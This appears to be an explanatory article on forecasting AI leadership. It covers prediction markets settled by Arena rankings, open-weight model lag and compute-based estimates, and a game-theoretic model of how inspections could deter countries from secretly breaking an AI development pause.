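On Polymarket, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model on a given date. A contract pays $1 if the company it names does, so a price of three cents implies a 3% chance. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* (2026) recorded a price of three cents for xAI on 29 July, down from four cents a week earlier.

The contracts need an exact rule for what "best" means. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the winner is the company in first place on Arena's public ranking. If two models have the same score, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI. If the website is down, the market waits until it comes back.

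Arena's ranking and the ECI can easily put different models first. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro led the ECI. A trader who correctly judged that OpenAI had the most capable model could still have lost money in a market settled by Arena's ranking.

Arena's votes can also produce more than one ranking, because Arena can adjust its ratings for the length and formatting of replies, which it calls style control. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* describes a market that used the scores at noon Eastern time on 31 January 2026, with style control off. Accrue also lists a December 2025 market that used the scores with style control on. If a model's long, neatly formatted replies win it many votes, the two rules could pick different companies.

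A market is well calibrated if events priced at 3% happen about 3% of the time. Checking this requires many results, with prices recorded before each one. Suppose xAI's real chance of winning was 10% every month while traders priced it at 3%. Traders would need 29 independent monthly markets, or nearly two and a half years, to have a 95% chance of seeing xAI win at least once.

Only one company could win the December 2025 market, so its 18 contracts don't count as 18 separate tests. About a fifth of the $2.4 million traded was on Mistral, whose contract now shows 0% because it has settled, which doesn't tell us what traders believed beforehand. The market for the end of 2026 is still open, so neither market can show whether the prices were accurate forecasts.

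### Lags, trends and compute

Forecasters can extend the lag itself, extend each developer's scores, or work out the lag from compute.

The safest forecast is probably that the lag will stay roughly where it is. Epoch AI's two general estimates, made seven months apart, were three and four months. But that forecast can be wrong for a single developer if it goes a long time between releases. EconoTimes reports that computing limits could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when customers first got it. If Moonshot releases nothing better for six months, its lag will grow to nearly eight months, or nearly 14 if it waits a year.

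Extrapolating from each developer's past scores works best for fixed target scores, such as 161. It fails when past gains included something a company can do only once, such as adding reasoning, or when a company runs short of chips. The results also depend on which companies are chosen. scaling01 acknowledges that Moonshot and Z.ai were the two fastest-growing Chinese developers, so the two companies' bets may just have succeeded. scaling01 also acknowledges that the period might have been lucky.

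Public scores also leave out models that are nearly ready. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and the companies released both within seven weeks. By October, open-weight models trailed by 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap to three.

Compute is the only one of the three that offers a reason for the lag. On Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains, a tenfold compute advantage is worth 12 months. If the advantage doubles to 20 times, the delay grows to

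12 × log(20) / log(10) ≈ 15.6 months

A growing compute gap should mean a growing lag. But estimates of efficiency gains vary too widely to predict a date, and distillation or a badly run company would also make the calculation wrong. Compute is therefore more useful for predicting whether the lag will grow than for predicting dates.

### Why a few months matter

A three-month error in estimating a lead makes little difference to someone choosing a chatbot, but it could matter a great deal to two governments that want to pause AI development. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, in which each side worries that the other will secretly continue.

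A few key inputs, including the six-month lag and the danger of racing, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed forecasts of AI development. Gan chose most of the others. The pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, AI would surpass the best human experts in every field 18 months later. Compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year.

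If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, v in the earlier formula is zero. With constant research speed, the follower catches up in

T = ln(1 + δ × gap / a) / δ

Gan sets this at 12 months, twice the lag, because copying slows as the gap closes. Both numbers hold only if the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, a share nobody has measured.

The gap doesn't change during the pause, but each month the follower has more chips to close it with. A secret programme that starts later therefore takes less time to catch up, which leaves the leader less time to discover it and respond.

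Gan then asks whether inspections could deter cheating at a price both countries would pay. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds, but leads back to the race if inspectors find out in time. To make cheating unattractive, the chance of discovery has to be at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

The less time inspectors have to find a secret programme, the higher their discovery rate must be. Each country gains 1.5 more from the pause than from racing, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, this limits monitoring to at most 0.056 expected discoveries a month.

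| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Discoveries needed per month | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The pause stops being worth it when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9. The AI Futures Project's own plan includes a five-year pause.

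Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 isn't a prediction. Halving that cost extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If both countries commit to equal safety research and verify it, the pause lasts until month 25.5. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating would go undetected 68% of the time, which many governments would find unacceptable.

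Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, but in the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months is overtaken and still reaches the final level of AI first. The payoffs also reflect much less danger than the scenario does. With the scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather let the other side cheat than restart such a dangerous race.

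The more durable result is that the lag in months isn't enough to judge how safe a lead is. If the six-month follower gets only 41% of its progress from copying and does more of its own research, the pause lasts 2.5 months instead of 18.9. If it has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months and the pause can't start. Benchmark scores don't show which of these kinds of follower a country is facing.

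Gan also calculates how long a lead must be for a pause to start when the follower copies nothing. The leader needs 11.6 months if the follower has equal compute, 7.3 if it has half as much and 4.9 if it has a quarter. By the same formula, it needs 2.9 months if the follower has a tenth. The best open-weight model was about three months behind on the Progress Index in December and about six months behind on the ECI in September. A pause could start with a six-month lead over a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute, but not with a three-month lead. This comparison is loose because Gan's scenario involves much more advanced AI than today's.
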